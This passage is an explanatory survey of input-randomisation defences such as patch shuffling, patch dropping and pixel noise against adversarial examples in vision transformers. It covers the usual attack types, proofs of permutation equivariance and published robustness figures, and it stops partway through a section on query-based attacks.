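# Input randomisation as a defence against adversarial examples in vision transformers

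## Adversarial examples, vision transformers and where randomness can enter

Input randomisation is a family of defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Each time an image classifier handles an image, the defence randomly changes the image, for example by adding a little noise to the pixels, shuffling some pieces of the picture or leaving a few out. Vision transformers are neural networks that cut an image into square patches and process the patches together. They are well suited to input randomisation because their design allows patches to be rearranged or left out.

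Researchers disagree about what the randomness achieves. It may make a model harder to fool, or it may only slow down the search for adversarial examples and make the results of that search harder to trust. It can also reduce accuracy on ordinary images, because scrambling an image removes information. The answer matters in practice. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, list vision transformers as the image encoders of several general-purpose vision systems, and name biometric checks, vehicle perception and medical imaging among the uses where an adversarial input could do harm.

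### Small changes to an image

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would make a network mislabel an image, and they found a barely visible one for every image they tried. Random noise was far less effective, with 51% of handwritten digits still classified correctly under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

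To say how slight a change must be, researchers set a perturbation budget. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, write the definition this way. Let *x* be an image whose *d* colour values lie between 0 and 1, let *y* be its correct class, and let *f*ₖ(*x*) be the score that the classifier gives to class *k*. An altered image x̂ is adversarial within the budget ε if

$$\arg\max_k f_k(\hat{x}) \neq y, \qquad \|\hat{x}-x\|_p \leq \epsilon, \qquad \hat{x}\in[0,1]^d .$$

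The value of *p* determines how the size of a change is measured. With *p* = ∞, the budget limits the largest change to any single colour value. With *p* = 2, it limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker can change some pixels more by changing others less.

A common budget is 8/255 with *p* = ∞. An ordinary digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each value by at most 8, about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128, and a red value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11. The attacker may change every colour value in every pixel at once.

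Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that such small steps can have a large effect because there are so many of them. Suppose a unit multiplies each of *n* inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total rises by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average absolute value of the weights. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an ε of 8/255 can raise the total by about 4,700*m*. Random steps of the same size mostly cancel, and with weights of equal size they would typically shift the total by about 12*m*.

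Other attackers can change a small region of an image freely but must leave the rest untouched. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) concerns these regions, called adversarial patches. In the physical world, a printed sticker can serve as one. An adversarial patch need not line up with the square patches into which a vision transformer divides the image.

Neither kind of budget captures everything a real attacker might do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this for budgets on pixel changes in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, but argue that a model that fails under such a budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

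### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights. With these the attacker can compute the gradient of the loss, which gives, for every colour value, the direction and rate at which a change would increase the model's error. The usual way to exploit it is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of their work. The attacker starts at a random point within the budget and repeats

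$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right),$$

where *L* is the loss, θ stands for the weights, α is the step size, and Π moves any value that has left the permitted range back to its edge.

Mądry and colleagues also used PGD for defence. In adversarial training, the trainer attacks the current model, then adjusts the weights so that the model classifies the attacked images correctly, and carries on in this way through the whole of training. Formally, the trainer looks for weights that minimise the average of the worst loss within the budget:

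$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

They tried this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale and seven PGD steps of size 2. The resulting network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design trained normally. Under a 20-step PGD attack, it classified 45.8% correctly. These figures are old, but other defences are still usually measured against adversarial training. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, still lists lower accuracy on clean data and the heavy computation needed for training as drawbacks of the method.

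Attackers often have no access to the model's weights. A query-based black-box attacker instead submits images and studies the model's outputs. If the outputs include a score for every class, the attack is score-based. In Square Attack, the attacker first adds faint vertical stripes to the image, then picks a square at a random position and shifts its colours as far as the perturbation budget allows. The attacker keeps the change only if it narrows the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest score among the other classes. The attacker then repeats this with new squares, which get smaller as the search goes on.

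A decision-based attacker sees only the model's final label. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) showed that this can be enough to construct an adversarial example. Its Boundary Attack starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, such as random pixels, and moves towards the original image in small random steps, discarding any step that would restore the correct label.

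Both kinds of search depend on comparing one output with the next. If the model is random, the attacker cannot tell whether a score fell because the last square helped or because the random draw was favourable. Brendel and colleagues had already pointed out that random elements in a model severely impede score-based attacks, and Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that randomised models were the most common class of model to defeat the gradient-free attacks of the day. Carlini's group saw this as a weakness of the attacks and called for better ones.

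A transfer attacker avoids the search by building a substitute model, attacking it with full knowledge, and sending the resulting images to the real target. This works because different networks often misclassify the same altered images, as Szegedy and colleagues had found. Its success depends on the substitute, so a model's apparent robustness depends on what the attacker has access to. Seven-step PGD on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network itself reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. When the images were made by attacking an independently trained copy, accuracy was 64.2%. With a copy that had no adversarial training, it was 86.0%, almost the same as on unaltered images.

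In all of these cases, it also matters whether the attacker knows about the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defender has completely specified the defence, and that is limited only by the threat model (the statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do). NIST counts such attacks as white-box. But someone who can only send queries may also know that a model shuffles its patches, and may respond by sending the same query many times and averaging the outputs.

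Gu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Non-additive Randomness on ViT against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, assume for their main experiments that the attacker does not know the defence strategy. Carlini and colleagues consider that assumption unreasonable even for black-box attackers. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

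### A 224 by 224 image inside a vision transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer by applying a design from language processing to images with as few changes as possible. Its ViT-Base model, with patches 16 pixels wide, processes a 224 by 224 colour photograph as follows.

The model first cuts the photograph into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches, each holding 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. It multiplies each patch by the same learned matrix (a linear projection) to produce a token, the vector that represents the patch from then on. In ViT-Base a token also has 768 entries, though larger versions use longer ones. The model then adds a class token at the start of the sequence, bringing the total to 197. This token belongs to no patch, and its final value determines the classification.

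The model then adds to each token a positional embedding, a vector that marks where the patch sits in the image. It needs this because self-attention is permutation equivariant, meaning that reordering its inputs only reorders its outputs in the same way. The embeddings of Dosovitskiy and colleagues are learned and start training with no information about the image's two-dimensional layout, so the model has to learn from data which positions are neighbours. Other models use fixed vectors built from sine waves, or rotary embeddings, which rotate the vectors used inside each attention layer and add nothing to the tokens. *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers* (2026) compares both with learned vectors. A defence that swaps added vectors would have to reassign the rotations instead in a rotary model.

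The tokens pass through twelve blocks, each with two main parts. In the self-attention part, the model compares every token with every other and converts the comparisons into weights that sum to one. Each token then receives a weighted average of information from all the tokens. ViT-Base runs twelve such comparisons, called heads, in parallel. The second part is a small network that processes each token separately. Both parts add their result to their input, so the original information carries through. After the last block, a classifier uses only the class token to compute one score per class, or 1,000 scores for the standard ImageNet dataset.

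The attention step does not require exactly 197 tokens, so a defender can delete some patches and run the same weights on the rest. A standard convolutional network, the older design that slides small filters across the image, takes a complete grid as input.

### Four places for randomness

Gu and colleagues classify random defences by whether the randomness is additive and whether it acts on the input or the model, which gives four combinations. Additive randomness adds noise to existing values, while non-additive randomness changes the data or the computation in some other way, for instance by moving or removing parts.

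| | In the input | In the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Additive** | Small noise defence: add Gaussian noise to the pixels | Parametric noise injection: add noise to the weights or to values inside the network |
| **Non-additive** | Random resizing and padding: shrink the image by a random amount, then pad it back to full size | Patch permutation: randomly swap the positional embeddings of some patches |

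They say that nobody had explored the lower right-hand cell as a defence against query-based attacks before their paper. They propose two methods for it besides patch permutation. Patch dropping removes each patch independently with a set probability. Attention perturbation leaves out a random share of the vector entries that the model uses to compare tokens. They tried rates between 1% and 10% for permutation and dropping, or roughly two to twenty patches in a 196-patch image.

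Randomising the input and randomising the model can have the same effect. According to Gu and colleagues, giving patch *i* the positional embedding of patch *j* is the same as moving the patches within the image. They also show that adding noise to a layer's weights is equivalent to adding noise to the next layer's input. Additive and non-additive randomisation differ more substantially. Pixel noise changes values without moving any patch, while permutation keeps every pixel value but changes the position the model assigns to some of them.

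Picking ten of 196 patches and rearranging them allows about 6.6 × 10²² possible draws, but an attacker does not need to try them all. Carlini and colleagues caution that an image that stays adversarial over a moderate number of draws will often stay adversarial over the rest. Expectation over transformation, which averages gradients over many draws before each attack step, is based on this idea.

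### Fresh draws, fixed secrets and noise in training

When defenders draw the random numbers matters as much as where they use them. If they draw new numbers for every prediction, the same image can receive different scores when submitted twice, and the attacker cannot know in advance which version of the model will handle the next submission. Carlini and colleagues accept this secrecy as legitimate under Kerckhoffs' principle, provided the attacker knows the distribution the numbers are drawn from.

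The defender can instead use a fixed secret, drawing one arrangement of patches, keeping it hidden and applying it to every image. The model then gives consistent answers, so query attacks can run as they would on an ordinary classifier, and the protection depends on the attacker not knowing the arrangement. Carlini and colleagues say that the defender must be able to replace such a secret easily and that an attacker must not be able to extract it through queries. Their example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector added to the model's output, which anyone can recover by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

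Randomness can also be used only during training. The finished model is then deterministic, so any benefit must come from its weights. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. They trained one network on images with random noise of up to ε on each pixel and another with exactly ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, then attacked both with a single gradient step of the same size. The networks misclassified 90.4% and 86.2% of the adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% after ordinary training and 17.9% after adversarial training. Random noise rarely points in the damaging direction, so training on it teaches a model little about that direction.

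### Accuracy before and after an attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The attack failure rate is the share of attacked images for which the attack finds no successful perturbation within its budget. As Carlini and colleagues note, papers differ on whether the model must classify the original image correctly for an altered version to count as adversarial, and that choice can reverse a ranking.

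Suppose that two defences face the same 1,000 images, and that the attacker bothers only with those the model first gets right.

| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Images correct before the attack | 800 | 650 |
| Successful attacks among those | 240 | 130 |
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 65% |
| Robust accuracy over all images | 56% | 52% |
| Attack failure rate | 70% | 80% |

B is the better defence by attack failure rate, but A classifies more images correctly both with and without an attack. The failure rate favours B because it leaves out the 350 images that B misclassifies without an attack, and those may well include the ones that would have been easiest to attack. The ambiguity also occurs in published work. Gu and colleagues at one point call a failure rate of 92.6% "robust accuracy" for a model with a clean accuracy of 81.4%, although robust accuracy over all images could hardly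 exceed clean accuracy.

Randomised models are also harder to evaluate because they may classify the same image correctly on one draw and wrongly on the next. If a model mislabels an unaltered photograph in 5% of draws, someone who submits it 100 times has a 99.4% chance of seeing at least one error. An evaluator who stops at the first wrong label would record a successful attack, while one who tests the final image again on fresh draws would probably record a failure. A robustness figure for a randomised defence therefore needs a rule for what counts as success, along with the number of queries or gradient steps the attacker was allowed. Even then, the figure is an upper bound, since a stronger attack may succeed where the first one failed.

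## Why self-attention ignores patch order and what positional embeddings change

Patch permutation and patch dropping are possible because self-attention treats its input as an unordered collection of tokens. A short proof makes this precise and shows which kinds of shuffling can change a prediction.

### The proof for one attention head

Let the *n* tokens be the rows of a matrix *X*, each with *d* entries. A single attention head multiplies *X* by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value for every token, and combines them as follows:

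$$Q = XW_q,\quad K = XW_k,\quad V = XW_v,\qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad \mathrm{Attn}(X) = AV .$$

The entry in row *i* and column *j* of *QK*ᵀ is a score that determines how much token *j* contributes to the output for token *i*. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each row by its sum to give the weights for each token's weighted average of the values.

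Reordering the tokens multiplies *X* on the left by a permutation matrix *P*, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Kutscher, Chan and colleagues (2025) state in *REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models* that Attn(*PX*) = *P* Attn(*X*) for every *P*.

1. The head computes queries, keys and values from each token separately, so reordering the tokens only reorders them, giving *PQ*, *PK* and *PV*.
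2. The new scores are (*PQ*)(*PK*)ᵀ = *P*(*QK*ᵀ)*P*ᵀ. These are the old numbers with rows and columns rearranged in the same way.
3. Each row still contains the same scores, so it has the same sum after exponentiation, and every score receives the same weight as before. The new weights are therefore *PAP*ᵀ.
4. Multiplying by the new values gives *PAP*ᵀ*PV*. Since *P*ᵀ*P* is the identity matrix, this equals *PAV*, the old output reordered.

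The rest of a transformer block preserves this equivariance because the feed-forward network and normalisation layers process each token separately. *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (2019) extends the proof to a whole block with several heads and a feed-forward network, and *Permutation Equivariance of Transformers and Its Applications* (2023) adds the normalisation layers. A stack of twelve equivariant blocks is also equivariant, because each block passes the same reordering on to the next.

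To classify an image, the model uses only the class token. Give it index 0, and shuffle the patches while leaving it in place. Its output from an attention head is

$$\frac{\sum_{j} e^{\,q_0\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}\; v_j}{\sum_{j} e^{\,q_0\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}},$$

and neither sum depends on the order of its terms. *Augmented Equivariant Attention Networks for Microscopy Image Reconstruction* (2020) proves the corresponding result for attention with a learned query that does not depend on the input. The class token's query in the first block is exactly of that kind. In later blocks the query does depend on the image, but only through sums like these, so the final class token is the same for every arrangement of the patches.

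A small example can be checked by hand. Let every token be a single number and let all three weight matrices equal 1, so that a token is its own query, key and value. The class token is 1, patch A is 0 and patch B is 2. The class token's scores against the three tokens are 1, 0 and 2, which exponentiate to 2.718, 1 and 7.389. Dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665, and the class token's output is 0.245 × 1 + 0.090 × 0 + 0.665 × 2 = 1.575. The same calculation for the patches, in both orders, gives these outputs:

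| Order of the tokens | Slot 0 | Slot 1 | Slot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token, A, B | 1.575 | 1.000 | 1.851 |
| Class token, B, A | 1.575 | 1.851 | 1.000 |

### Equivariant layers, invariant predictions

Self-attention is, strictly, equivariant to order, although papers on vision transformers often call it "invariant". Examples include *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021), *Masked Jigsaw Puzzle* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022), and Gu and colleagues' argument for patch permutation. In the example, the outputs of A and B changed places when the inputs did, whereas an invariant layer would have produced the same output for both orders. Invariance appears only when the model reduces the tokens to a single prediction, through the class token or by averaging all tokens.

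Calling self-attention "invariant" to patch order is imprecise, but it does little harm in image classification, where the prediction really is invariant without positional information. It would mislead anyone working on segmentation, where the model labels every patch. Without positional information, a segmentation model given a shuffled photograph would produce a label map shuffled in the same way.

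### Adding the positions back

Write the positional embeddings as the rows of a matrix *E*, so that the input to the first block is *X* + *E*. If someone shuffles the patches and leaves the embeddings where they are, the input becomes

$$PX + E = P\,(X + P^{-1}E).$$

The outer *P* only reorders the output patch tokens and doesn't affect the class token, so the prediction is the same as for *X* + *P*⁻¹*E*, where the patches stay in place and the inverse permutation shuffles the embeddings. Gu and colleagues rely on this equivalence when they swap embeddings instead of pixels.

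In the example, suppose the positional embedding adds 0.5 to the patch in slot 1 and subtracts 0.5 from the patch in slot 2. With A in slot 1 and B in slot 2, the patch tokens are 0.5 and 1.5, and the class token's output is 1.160. Swapping the patches makes the tokens 2.5 and −0.5, and the output rises to 2.120. Swapping the embeddings instead gives −0.5 and 2.5, the same two tokens in the other order, so the output is again 2.120.

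A swap of two patches is its own inverse. Longer cycles differ from their inverses, but a defence that draws uniformly from all arrangements is as likely to draw a shuffle as its inverse, so the defender can implement it either way. In both versions, the pixels that an attacker has altered stay inside their patch, and the defence changes only the position that the model assigns to them.

The equivalence holds only if the shuffle moves whole patches on the model's own grid. Naseer and colleagues cut images into grids of various sizes before shuffling the pieces, and accuracy peaked when the grid matched the model's 196 patches. Shuffling on any other grid also breaks up the patches' contents.

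"Order" can therefore mean either the sequence in which a program lists the tokens or the match between a patch's content and its place in the image. Kutscher and colleagues tested the first by training models on patches listed row by row, column by column, along a spiral and in three other ways, letting the positional embeddings adapt to each listing. The vision transformer reached about 37.5% accuracy on ImageNet every time. Transformer-XL, which processes a sequence in segments and keeps a memory of earlier ones, gained 1.9 percentage points from the column-by-column listing and lost 6.4 from the spiral. Shuffling defences change the match between content and place, and the proof does not cover that change once positional embeddings are present.

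### Dropping patches, and architectures that complicate it

The attention formula works with any number of tokens. The learned matrices have one row for each entry in a token, and the softmax normalises over however many scores there are. Only the table of positional embeddings has one row per patch. If a defender adds the embeddings before deleting some tokens, the remaining tokens keep their correct positions. Deleting tokens also saves computation, since removing 10% of 196 patches cuts the number of comparisons between tokens by about 19%.

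Liu, Li and Yang (2026) write in *Active Spatial Guidance* that models with learned absolute embeddings typically need to interpolate them when the image size changes, because the embedding table covers only the original grid.

Dropping a patch differs from painting it black, although papers use similar names for both. A black patch still produces a token, which receives some of the attention. In the three-token example without positions, deleting patch B gives the class token an output of 0.731, while keeping B but setting its value to 0 gives 0.576.

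In a convolutional network, patches can be blacked out but not removed. A convolutional filter has a separate weight for each neighbour of a pixel, such as the one above or the one to the left, and a missing patch leaves some of those weights with no value to multiply. If the patches are shuffled, the filter combines pixels across borders that do not exist in the original image. Some transformers have the same limits because they contain convolutions. Liu and colleagues give the example of SegFormer, a segmentation model that has no positional embeddings but uses overlapping patches and small convolutions. Removing the positional embeddings from a vision transformer makes it insensitive to patch order only if no other part of the network depends on which patches are neighbours.

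Swin, a widely used variant, computes attention inside small square windows and shifts the windows between layers so information can cross their borders. The windows have fixed positions on the grid, so moving a patch changes which patches it can exchange information with. Kutscher and colleagues prove a similar result for Longformer, in which each token attends mainly to a sliding window of neighbours. Dropping patches from Swin would also leave its windows unevenly filled and disrupt the layers that merge each group of four neighbouring tokens into one.

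Many newer models supply positions inside the attention step. Swin's second version adds a bias to each score that depends on the distance between the two patches. If *S* is the matrix of scores and *B* the matrix of biases, shuffling the patches gives

$$PSP^\top + B = P\,(S + P^{-1}BP)\,P^\top .$$

The equivalence still holds, but a defender who wants to leave the patches in place must now rearrange both the rows and the columns of *B* in every layer. Rotary embeddings also need rearranging in every layer, because the model applies them in each one. Shuffling the image patches themselves avoids this. Dropping tokens works with either scheme as long as each remaining token keeps its original coordinates, because renumbering the tokens from 1 would change nearly all of their positions.

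### How much trained classifiers rely on position

The mathematics leaves open how strongly a trained model uses its positional embeddings. *Masked Jigsaw Puzzle*, presented at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2023, gives the most detailed figures. Ren and colleagues wanted to protect privacy, since positional embeddings help an eavesdropper to reconstruct training images from the gradients that participants share in joint training. Their method changes training in four steps:

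1. It selects blocks of neighbouring patches covering a chosen share of the image.
2. It shuffles the selected patches among themselves.
3. It replaces their positional embeddings with one shared, learned "unknown" embedding.
4. It adds a small extra loss that rewards the remaining embeddings for encoding their coordinates accurately.

The main test model was DeiT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million parameters trained on ImageNet with heavy data augmentation. Besides clean accuracy, Ren and colleagues measured consistency, the share of images whose predicted class stays the same after the jigsaw procedure is applied to part of the image. In their main comparison, they applied it to 15% of the patches, or about 29 of 196.

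| Share of patches shuffled in training | Clean accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0% | 64.0% |
| 3% | 80.5% | 82.9% |
| 9% | 80.3% | 88.1% |
| 15% | 80.4% | 90.5% |
| 21% | 80.2% | 92.3% |
| 27% | 80.3% | 93.1% |

Consistency rose by 29 percentage points without reducing clean accuracy. Beyond 27%, consistency stopped improving and accuracy began to decline. Without the method, Swin's consistency was only 41.5%, compared with 51.5% for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. Swin's low consistency fits the role of fixed windows in its design.

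When all the selected patches share one embedding, swapping them only reorders the tokens, which by equivariance cannot affect DeiT's class token. The jigsaw step is therefore redundant. The test only hides the positions of some patches, so the rise in consistency does not quite show that the models learned to cope with misplaced patches. Giving patches wrong positions is a harsher test. When Ren and colleagues shuffled patches in training but gave them the embeddings of their new positions, consistency reached only 73.8%, and clean accuracy fell from 79.8% to 79.2%.

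Their accuracy figures for images with 27% of the patches shuffled show the same difference:

| Model | Original images | 27% of patches shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 78.1% | 18.7% |
| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 36.0% |
| DeiT-S with Masked Jigsaw Puzzle | 80.5% | 62.9% |
| DeiT-S trained without positional embeddings | 77.5% | 77.5% |

The ordinary models lost more than half of their accuracy when about 53 patches were out of place. The jigsaw-trained model did much better, but it had the "unknown" embedding to mark the affected patches. Without that embedding its accuracy was 40.6%, close to ordinary DeiT-S. (Ren and colleagues label this last result as coming from unshuffled images, but its accompanying measurements are identical to those for shuffled ones, so the label is probably a slip.)

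The model without positional embeddings had a consistency of 100%, exactly as the proof requires. Leaving out the embeddings lowered clean accuracy by only 2.3 points, whereas a classifier trained with them can lose 44 points when the positions are wrong.

*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* seems to disagree. Naseer and colleagues wrote that transformers show "high permutation invariance" and that positional encoding has a limited effect. They were comparing transformers with convolutional networks, which lost more accuracy than DeiT models when the image was shuffled. They also found that a DeiT without positional encoding performed reasonably well and tolerated shuffling better than one with it, which agrees with the later figures. But because DeiT-S fell to 36%, "high" is best read as "higher than in a convolutional network".

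Even that advantage depends on training. Naseer and colleagues trained some DeiT models on images with altered textures, so that the models had to classify objects by shape. Shuffling then lowered their accuracy about as much as it did for a ResNet trained in the same way. A plausible explanation is that ordinary DeiT models withstand some shuffling because they rely partly on local textures, such as fur or feathers, which survive inside a patch even when the animal's overall shape is lost.

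*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) identifies 20 internal features that carry positional information in a ViT-B and edits them as they enter the second block, leaving the pixels unchanged. Giving patches the positional features of other patches lowered accuracy by 25 to 32 percentage points across the models tested. A control edit that kept the position the same lowered it by at most 0.7 points, so the larger loss must come from the wrong positions rather than from editing the network.

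The modest drop in performance from leaving out positions may also be avoidable. Liu and colleagues trained vision transformers of the recent DINOv3 design from scratch on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Models without positional information did worse than those with learned or rotary embeddings. The researchers then added a training loss that made the final patch tokens predict their own row and column, and discarded the predictor after training. These models still received no positional input, but by the end of training they did better than models with either kind of embedding. Because they process separate patches with plain attention, shuffling the patches cannot change a prediction made from the class token or an average of the patch tokens. It is uncertain whether the gain would hold on larger datasets.

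### Missing patches

Vision transformers tolerate missing patches far better than misplaced ones. Naseer and colleagues set the pixels of randomly chosen patches to zero and averaged the results over five runs on the ImageNet validation images. With half of each image black, DeiT-S still classified 70% of images correctly, while ResNet-50 fell to 0.1%, the rate of random guessing among 1,000 classes. The larger DeiT-B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 75.5% with half the patches black, and to 37% with nine-tenths black.

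Training explains part of the gap between the two architectures. The DeiT recipe includes augmentations that erase or replace parts of the training images, so black regions are less unfamiliar to these models. Aligning the black regions with the patch grid also helps. Blacking out the same share of the image as scattered single pixels, which damages every patch, lowered accuracy.

In another test, Naseer and colleagues moved the whole object but kept its parts together. They shrank each image to 128 by 128 pixels and placed it in one corner of a black 224 by 224 frame. DeiT-S averaged 62.9%, and its results for the four corners differed by only about half a point. ResNet-50 averaged 5.4%. Some of the loss for DeiT-S must come from the lower resolution, so the absolute location of an object seems to matter very little. Shuffling destroys the arrangement of the parts relative to each other.

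These occlusion results are encouraging for patch dropping, although blacked-out patches still contribute tokens, unlike dropped ones. Removing 10% of the patches is a much milder change than blacking out half of them.

### Shuffling in vision-language models

In a vision-language model, a vision transformer, or encoder, converts an image into tokens, which a language model processes together with the text of a question. In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) shuffled all the vision tokens between the encoder and the language model in LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy on VQAv2, a set of general questions about photographs, fell from 78.2% to 77.4%. The largest drop across four benchmarks was 2.7 points, on GQA, which has many questions about how objects relate to one another.

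Qi and colleagues concluded that the language model treats an image as a "bag of tokens". They argue that the vision tokens drown out the positional signal because, as vectors, they are tens to thousands of times longer than the text tokens. But they shuffled the tokens after the encoder had applied its own positional embeddings, so each token may already have carried information about its place. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) supports this possibility. It distinguishes ordering information supplied by the encoder from ordering information constructed by the language model, and finds that one model, Pixtral, relies almost entirely on the second kind. Shuffling after the encoder is therefore a weaker intervention than shuffling the patches of the image, and its small effect is weak evidence of how a classifier would respond.

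The results also vary widely between models. In *Vision Token Manipulation Attacks on Cloud-Edge Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied tampering with tokens sent from a device to a server, but their simplest manipulation is a random shuffle at the same point. They applied it to two families of open models from 2025. The table shows accuracy on OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, and MMBench, a broader test of image understanding, before and after shuffling all the vision tokens.

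| Model | OCRBench, original | OCRBench, shuffled | MMBench, original | MMBench, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.7% | 77.7% | 79.9% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 84.0% | 78.7% | 88.4% | 86.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 82.7% | 22.4% | 83.2% | 69.7% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 86.6% | 26.4% | 87.0% | 75.8% |

The Qwen models lost little on either test, while the InternVL models could hardly read text any more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the families differ in robustness because they combine vision and language differently, but they did not isolate a cause. The task matters too, because reading a word depends on the order of its letters, while many questions about a photograph depend only on what is in it.

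With only 10% of the tokens shuffled, most losses were below 2 points. But Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell from 47.3% to 27.9% on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about figures, so a small average loss can hide a large loss on a particular task.

Setting 10% of the tokens to zero had even less predictable effects. On MMBench, it lowered Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score by 0.1 points and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's by 55 points. The zeroed tokens stay in the sequence, so the 7B model's drop does not show that it would fail if the tokens were removed.

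In language models, unlike in vision transformers, each token can attend only to those before it, so token order affects the result even when every token keeps its correct position label. *Random Wins All* (2026) randomised this order in LLaVA-type models during both training and evaluation, while keeping the labels matched to the tokens, and performance improved on every benchmark tested. As in the vision transformers of Kutscher and colleagues, the models did not need the original order once they had correct positions.

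### Two consequences for shuffling defences

Shuffling reduces clean accuracy only slightly when a model relies little on the arrangement of patches. A defender can look for such a model, train one to be tolerant, or shuffle only a few patches, as Gu and colleagues do in their tests of patch permutation. But tolerance also leaves an attacker with less randomness to deal with. Ren and colleagues measured the squared distance between the class token's final values with and without the jigsaw procedure. It fell from 16.6 to 4.0 as the share of patches shuffled in training rose from 0% to 27%, while consistency rose from 64% to 93%. The remaining distance could still help a defender, because an attacker who receives scores may see them fluctuate even when the predicted class does not change.

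Shuffling the patches does not change the scores of a model with no positional information. Clean accuracy is unaffected, but every attack works as it would against an undefended model. Patch permutation randomises the output only through the model's use of position, and the loss of accuracy comes from the same source. Patch dropping can randomise the scores even without positional embeddings, because it changes which tokens enter the average.

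## Experiments with attackers who can only query the model

Patch permutation and patch dropping change a vision transformer's scores slightly at every prediction. An attacker who can only submit images has to compare those scores, so these defences ought to work best against query attacks. In Gu and colleagues' main experiment, an attack that fooled an undefended vision transformer on 98.8% of images failed on 92.6% of them once the model shuffled some of its patches. But the attack was very short, and the researchers did not test an attacker who averages the model's answers to repeated queries. In other researchers' tests of defences that add random pixel noise, averaging often undid much of the protection.

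### How a query attack finds its way

Let *y* be the correct class of an image, and let

$$F(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{k\neq y} f_k(x)$$

be the margin by which its score leads the next-best class. The model misclassifies the image when *F* falls below zero. The attacker wants to lower *F* but cannot compute its gradient.

One solution is to estimate the gradient by finite differences. The attacker picks a random direction *u*, moves the image a small distance μ along it and measures how much the margin changes:

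$$\hat g = \frac{F(x+\mu u) - F(x)}{\mu}\,u .$$

NES, an early query attack, approximates the gradient by averaging many estimates of it, then uses this approximation to take a step of projected gradient descent. Square Attack uses random search instead.

Both methods depend on the difference *F*(*x* + μ*u*) − *F*(*x*). Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, studied a defence that adds fresh Gaussian noise of size ν to every submitted image. The attacker then measures

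$$F(x+\mu u+\nu v_1) - F(x+\nu v_2),$$

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are independent random draws that do not cancel. Patch permutation does the same with two random arrangements of the patches.

Suppose that a step truly lowers the margin by 0.002, and that each answer varies with a standard deviation of 0.02. The difference between two answers then has a standard deviation of about 0.028, fourteen times the change the attacker is looking for. A single comparison points the right way 53% of the time, which is little better than tossing a coin. Averaging *n* pairs of answers divides the standard deviation by √*n*, so the noise shrinks to the size of the signal when

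$$n = \frac{2\times 0.02^2}{0.002^2} = 200 .$$

Judging one direction would take 400 queries (200 pairs), and the attacker would still get it wrong 16% of the time. With 800 pairs, the error rate falls to about 2%. The number of queries needed depends heavily on the size of the signal. If the attacker can find a step that changes the margin by 0.02, two pairs are as informative as the 200 were before.

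The jitter in this example is realistic. In *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, Byun, Go and Kim (2021) added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, or about 2.5 steps on the 0–255 scale, to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and ran each image through a small convolutional network 100 times. The margin's standard deviation averaged 0.04. At that level, the example would need 800 pairs to reduce the noise to the size of the signal.

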